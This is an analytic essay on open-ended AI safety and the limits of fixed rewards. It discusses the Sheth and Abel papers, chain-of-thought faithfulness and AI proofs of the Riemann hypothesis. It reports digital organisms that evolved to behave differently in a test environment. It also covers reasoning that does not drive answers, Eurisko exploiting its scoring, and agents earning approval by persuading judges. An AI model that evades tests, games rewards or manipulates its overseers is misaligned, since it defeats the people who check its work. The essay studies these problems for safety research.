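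In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable because, under Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition, some later product is always harder to predict. A safety test may therefore reveal little about what such a system will produce much later.

The argument is sound for a single test, but it doesn't rule out continuous supervision. However long the robot has wandered along the endless corridor, the expected squared error is 100 for a prediction 100 steps ahead but only 1 for the next step. Inspectors can stay one step behind such a system if they can assess each product before the next one arrives. A system can also be hard to predict but harmless, like the wandering robot.

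Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward provides a basis for prediction because high-scoring behaviour is more likely. The digital evolution cases weaken this contrast because they show that a fixed reward makes the score more predictable than the behaviour. Sims could have predicted that his creatures would move fast, but he didn't predict that they would do so by falling over.

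They also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Their main example is OpenClaw, a system of AI agents for which users wrote more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of launch. A security audit of the skill registry found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that a system can grow faster than its safety checks, but not that this is unavoidable. In mathematics, for instance, a proof checker lets a search produce new proofs quickly without accepting invalid ones. The trade-off is more convincing in fields where checking requires slow experiments or human judgement.

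One remedy is to confine exploration to behaviours within a small distance of those known to be safe, but this prevents large surprises, including welcome ones. When a robot walks normally, each foot touches the ground perhaps half of the time. If the limit allowed that share to change by only a fifth, the search could not have reached the elbow walk, in which the feet never touch the ground.

A second remedy is to have the system explain its reasoning in ordinary language, so that people can spot problems early. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations reflect how a model reaches its answers. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. They then cut its written reasoning short at every point and checked whether the probability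 of its final answer changed. On 19 tasks, training reduced the reasoning's effect on the answer. In some cases, the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. Adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer corrected this without lowering accuracy, but the added reward is also a proxy and might be open to hacking too.

Hughes and colleagues suggest designing systems that teach people as they go. They point out that a system is, by definition, no longer open-ended for people who can't learn from its products, so making it understandable is part of making it useful. But people who understand a system may still be unable to steer it. Many open-ended systems have no clear objective to adjust, and Hughes and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to direct one effectively while keeping it open-ended.

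Since people can't inspect everything, Sheth and colleagues also propose automated overseers, perhaps open-ended themselves, that would adapt along with the system. But if open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, an open-ended overseer would be too. Some critics doubt that any constraint would work on such systems. Sheth and colleagues reply that studying the risks early can prevent failures and clumsy regulation later. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that constraints would work.

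A case in Lehman and colleagues' collection shows how an overseer's tests can fail when they run in a separate environment. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant's speed in an isolated test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while, then rose again. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's inputs, so the faster ones passed.

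Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Ofria knew that copying speed was exactly what he had to measure, so he could finally solve the problem by tracking it in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

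## What a fixed reward cannot express or recognise

Ofria could fix his test because he wanted low copying speed, which can be expressed as a number. Other designers may want something that no ordinary reward can express, or hope for discoveries whose value nobody can describe in advance. Some leading reinforcement learning researchers still think that a simple fixed reward may be enough to produce intelligence.

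### The case that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. They argue that even a simple goal requires many abilities in a rich environment. A squirrel that only tries to reduce its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, choose hiding places, remember them and mislead other squirrels about them. These abilities are useful in the forest even though the reward doesn't specify them. AlphaZero likewise learned to balance influence and territory in Go from a reward for winning, whereas earlier researchers had tried to formalise such skills one at a time.

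Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful learner in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence, but they give no guarantee about how long this would take. If they are right, the choice of reward may matter little. They imagine an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools or build a company.

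A fixed reward could lead an agent to new concepts. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would have a reason to invent a theory of tides if it needed one, but the reward would favour the theory only as far as it helped the agent collect pebbles.

The hypothesis concerns abilities and does not tell a designer which goal to choose. Silver and colleagues expect a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness to learn to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. The designer can add penalties, but then a person has supplied the missing knowledge and has to check it again whenever the family gets a new pet or has a child. The objection does not refute the claim about abilities, since a destructive robot would need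 intelligence too, but it shows that maximising reward won't give an agent values the reward omits.

### Several aims in one number

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar, a single number at each step, and say that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object that weighting can make the best compromise unattainable. They also recall that Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

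Suppose a self-driving taxi can take three routes. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a balanced route scores 4 on both. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two totals is at least 5, so the balanced route never has the highest total.

The designer can use a different formula, such as the smaller of the two scores, which gives the balanced route 4 and the others 0. The result is still a single number, but the taxi can't calculate it until the trip ends, so it gets no guidance along the way. Vamplew and colleagues describe the same problem for a goal with a threshold, because a total that passes the threshold early in a run may fall below it later.

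One recommendation is to give the agent a separate reward for each objective and a formula for combining them. If passengers begin to care more about safety, the designer changes the formula, and the agent can reuse what it has learned about each objective. An agent trained on one combined number has to learn a new policy from new rewards. Separate rewards therefore have a substantial practical advantage wherever people's preferences change quickly, but this doesn't show that a single scalar reward cannot express the goal.

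Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give the best reply in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They accept that separate rewards can express goals that a single scalar reward cannot, but point out that every such goal violates at least one standard condition of rational preference.

Suppose a company wants its taxi to be as fast as possible while using at most 5 units of energy per trip on average. The fast route takes 10 minutes and 8 units, and the slow route takes 20 minutes and 2 units. Always driving fast breaks the limit, so the company prefers always driving slowly. Choosing the route by coin flip averages 15 minutes and 5 units, so the company prefers that to either. But the coin flip only replaces half of the slow trips with fast ones, and the company ranked always driving fast below always driving slowly. These preferences violate the independence condition, under which replacing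 part of a gamble with something worse should not improve it.

Penalising the taxi for energy use does not help. With a penalty of 1⅔ minutes per unit, both routes total 23⅓ minutes, so every mixture of them scores the same, including the one that always breaks the limit. With any other penalty, either always driving fast or always driving slowly scores best, so no penalty makes tossing the coin the single best policy.

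Engineers often work with average limits like this, and such limits don't seem irrational. The reply therefore supports Sutton's remark only for people whose preferences meet the conditions.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways a designer might specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind of specification, the paper proves that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express.

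For example, an agent visits two rooms once each and goes left or right in each. The designer wants it to take the same direction in both rooms and does not mind which. The rewards in the first room are a for left and b for right, and in the second room c for left and d for right.

| First room | Second room | Total reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | a + c | Yes |
| Right | Right | b + d | Yes |
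| Left | Right | a + d | No |
| Right | Left | b + c | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Suppose left-left and right-right both earn the highest possible total, M. The unacceptable totals then add up to 2M, and since neither can exceed M, both must equal M. Any reward that makes both acceptable choices optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

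Letting left-left and right-right earn different amounts does not help. Both must still beat the mixed choices, so the acceptable totals would have to add up to more than the unacceptable ones, which is impossible. Discounting does not help either, because it only multiplies c and d by the same number. Abel and colleagues illustrate the result with the opposite task, in which the agent must choose differently in the two states. They also mention an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction.

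The designer can still easily get acceptable behaviour by rewarding left in both rooms. But the reward cannot express that the designer would be equally happy with right in both, so the designer has to make a choice that the task was meant to leave open.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. But Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where an agent will operate may therefore be unable to write its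 reward in advance.

### The conditions behind the reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what this assumes. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. A Markov reward can express the preference if and only if it meets five conditions:

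1. Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is preferred.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

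John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that the first four conditions are equivalent to giving each history a number u, its utility, and ranking gambles by their average utility. The fifth condition lets the utility of a whole history break up into rewards for single steps:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the Markov reward for step t and h is the rest of the history.

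The two-room task breaks the fifth condition. In the second room, the designer prefers left to right if the agent went left in the first room, and right to left if it went right. The condition requires both preferences to be the same underlying preference multiplied by a non-negative factor. Such a factor can weaken or cancel the preference but cannot reverse it.

The other conditions exclude different goals. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that people sometimes cannot compare justice with mercy, which differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare the two violates completeness. Someone who would not risk injury for a cleaner kitchen, however small the chance, violates continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a reward can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values.

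Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people often behave irrationally by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This distinction accounts for mistakes, but not for a person who has thought carefully about justice and mercy and still can't rank them, because that person's goal is itself incomplete.

### What remembering past actions repairs

The two-room task becomes expressible if the state in the second room also records the previous action. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for repeating that action (left-left or right-right) and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov because the present state now includes the relevant part of the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests treating the algorithm's failure to find a reward as a sign that the state may be leaving something out.

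Everyday tasks often need such memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. The state has to record the outstanding request.

Memory can also help a reward express some attitudes to risk. In an example like one in Bowling and colleagues' paper, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus three times the variance. An agent that always chooses 1 ends with a total of 1 or 2, so its policy scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that chooses the opposite of what it first received always ends with a total of 1, so its policy scores 1. To follow this better policy, the agent must know the first reward, so the state must include it. *On the Limitations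 of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express risk-sensitive tasks and two other classes of task.

The most extreme version of this repair puts the whole history into the state. Bowling and colleagues point out that any preference meeting the first four conditions then has a reward, which is the change in utility at each step. But a real agent may not be able to store or compute that reward. In the twenty-move maze, the robot could have about 1.5 trillion different histories of moves, and it would seldom see the same one twice. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a similar problem with adding past rewards to the state, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

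*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a compromise in which a small machine moves between a fixed number of internal states as events occur, and its current state determines the reward. The coffee robot needs only two states, "requested" and "not requested". Such a machine can't count visits without limit, so it could not replace the growing archive in novelty search, which also applies a fixed rule to history.

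Adding memory doesn't fix every violation. The taxi company's preference still violates independence even if the taxi records every trip, and a judge can't learn from a complete trial record how to rank justice against mercy.

### The vocabulary gap

The theorems start from a fixed list of possible observations and actions and a preference that somebody already has. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) asks where new items on the list would come from. Before anyone could search for a theory of heat in terms of entropy, somebody had to introduce the concept of entropy. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing and keeping such concepts the vocabulary gap. They argue that current AI systems are strong at searching and recombining within a vocabulary but mostly inherit that vocabulary from their training data.

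They propose two conditions for a useful new concept. Let F be a family of tasks, and S(f) the length of the shortest solution to task f that a search can find within a fixed budget. S(f) is infinite if the search finds none. Adding a concept c, whose definition has length L(c), changes S(f) to S′(f).

- Compression: L(c) + Σ S′(f) < Σ S(f), where the sums run over all tasks in F. The concept saves more across the family than its own definition costs.
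- Feasibility: for some tasks, S(f) is infinite but S′(f) is finite. The concept brings them within reach.

Suppose a programming language has ten instructions and a search can test 2 million programs. It can try every program of up to six instructions, about 1.1 million, but not every program of seven. Three tasks have six-instruction solutions that share a sequence of five instructions. If that sequence becomes a single new instruction, each solution shrinks to two instructions. Their total length falls from 18 instructions to 6, or to 11 if we count the five in the definition. A fourth task, whose ten-instruction solution contains the same sequence, now needs only six. The language now has eleven instructions, which gives about 1.95 million programs of up to six instructions, so the search can test them all and find the fourth solution.

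As written, the two conditions do not work together. If any task was out of reach before, its length was infinite, which makes the right-hand side of the compression condition infinite. The condition then holds automatically if the concept brings every task within reach. If even one task stays out of reach, both sides are infinite and the condition fails, however useful the concept is. One fix would be to compare lengths only for tasks that the search could solve both with and without the concept.

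The example also shows that a concept can be useful even if it doesn't let the language express anything new. The old language could already express the ten-instruction program, but the search could not reach it. In a sufficiently rich formal language, the vocabulary gap therefore limits practical search, as the difficulty of factoring 8,051 does, but not what the specification contains.

DreamCoder is the best test of whether a fixed reward prevents a system from inventing concepts. It solves programming tasks, turns program fragments that recur in the solutions into reusable functions, and uses the larger library on later tasks. Its vocabulary therefore grows even though its evaluator stays the same. Cao and Yang acknowledge this growth but point out that DreamCoder works in narrow formal settings, on tasks that people supply. They rank it above FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which in their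 view improve solutions without extending the vocabulary. They place no system at the top level of their scale, where a system would also revise its own standards of success.

Cao and Yang describe a harder test, in which a model that has never seen any mathematics is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people and has to come up with the concept of number. They write that no current system can do this, but they report no experiment.

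An older case shows why such an experiment would need careful design. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician appeared to discover many mathematical concepts by altering small programs. Lenat later concluded that much of this success came from the programming language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics. A language model's training text could contribute just as much to apparent discoveries, and its contribution could be much harder to account for.

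### The verifier gap

Inventing a concept is of little use if the system discards it. Cao and Yang's verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept before its benefits appear. Part of this difficulty is delay, as in a drug trial that may take years even though researchers know in advance what would count as success.

A fixed evaluator can only score a concept on tasks it can already represent, so it misses the value of any new questions the concept lets people ask. For example, a panel that judged the concept of a gene only by the problems biologists could already state would have missed most of its value, because later questions about mutation or sequencing depend on the concept.

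Cao and Yang's own conditions have this limitation, because somebody has to choose the family F first. Cao and Yang also recommend discarding stored concepts that stop being useful by these conditions, but elsewhere they argue that an open-ended system must sometimes keep apparently useless concepts until a use turns up. A system that applied the conditions strictly would discard them.

The mathematical results of late 2026 are a good test of Cao and Yang's earlier paper. According to Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the November proof needed no new type of mathematics. This fits Cao and Yang's description of current systems as powerful searchers within an existing vocabulary.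 But it also suggests that they overestimate how often new vocabulary is needed, since the most famous open problem in mathematics was apparently solved without it.

Zador also compared the Riemann proof with four others, using a program to sort the files of each into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps crossed between fields. A proof could combine fields without introducing a new concept. The evidence is rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and the program sorted the files largely by their names.

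The proof is also very long. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof could still meet the compression condition, which concerns savings across many tasks, because its 17 million lines may contain definitions that would shorten other proofs. Researchers could test this by adding its lemmas to Lean's library and measuring how much shorter, or easier to find, other proofs become.

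De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs have given them no such insight. That is too sweeping, because experts have unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

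In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Tao's wish that mathematicians would put more effort into the stage at which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". A proof checker can confirm that both proofs are valid, but it cannot identify which is the right one in Tao's sense. This is an instance of the verifier gap.

### A fixed reward one level up

Defenders of fixed rewards can reply that any system that revises its goals by some procedure is still scored by a fixed function of its history, as in novelty search, because the procedure determines the current goal from that history. The evolved rewards in Bailey's simulated population can be redescribed this way, with the rule for updating them as the fixed part.

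The reply is correct but too general to be very informative. Silver and colleagues note that a designer can encode any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, and they intend their hypothesis as a stronger claim. Rewarding "whatever the procedure recommends next" only moves the difficulty into the procedure. To be useful, a higher-level reward has to guide a search towards good new goals or concepts that nobody has listed.

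The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's compression progress is a serious candidate. It rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its own experience. If L(h; θ) is the length of history h as encoded by a model with parameters θ, the reward for updating the model from θₜ₋₁ to θₜ is

L(h; θₜ₋₁) − L(h; θₜ).

Suppose an agent has stored 500 alternating zeros and ones digit by digit, using 500 bits. If it notices the pattern and describes it in 20 bits, it receives a reward of 480, the number of bits saved. It receives nothing for noticing the same pattern again, or for recording static, which can't be compressed. This fixed formula rewards new abstractions without specifying any of them in advance.

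Cao and Yang regard this as the existing theory that comes closest to valuing a change of concepts. They object that it measures progress only on experience the agent already has, using the kinds of model the agent already uses. The reward would favour a concept that organised past observations better over one that made a new field of questions possible. An agent might also keep earning reward from easy puzzles, each with a slightly different pattern, much as the goal-setting system in Sigaud and colleagues' example could go on counting forever.

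PowerPlay, another of Schmidhuber's proposals, searches for the simplest task the system cannot yet solve, together with a change to the system that lets it solve the task without losing any earlier skill. This rule is clear and generates new tasks indefinitely, but the simplest unsolved task may not be one that anybody cares about.

Human approval avoids that problem because people can reward things they could not have specified. Silver and colleagues propose it for "I'll know it when I see it" goals, with feedback from ratings, surveys or ordinary language. Before the search starts, the designer can fix the instruction "maximise approval" and the way people give feedback, but not the standard they apply, since they may change their minds as they learn during the search.

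The instruction is also as vague as Hertzmann's goal of a good song, so either people have to judge the search's results often or a model has to learn to predict their judgements. A learned model is quick, but it relies on past judgements, which are the least reliable guide to a concept unlike any that people have judged before.

Waiting to see a concept's real effects is even slower. Evolution, which Silver and colleagues describe as maximising reproductive success, took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms to produce human intelligence. If researchers had to wait ten years to learn whether each concept was fruitful, they could make only a few successive improvements in a career.

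Finally, a system can manipulate the reward. Lenat's later program, Eurisko, could revise its own rules of thumb, including those that judged what was worth pursuing. Some rules exploited the scoring system to earn credit without contributing anything useful. Silver and colleagues' pebble collector might learn to persuade people because their help leads to more pebbles. If the reward is approval, an agent can earn it directly by persuading its judges, whether or not its work is any good.

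Cao and Yang suggest estimating a concept's eventual value with quick substitutes, such as how well it compresses data, and correcting them whenever real outcomes arrive. This works best when the outcomes come soon. If a concept's value took as long to become clear as entropy's did, a system could spend decades optimising the substitute before anyone had the evidence to correct it.
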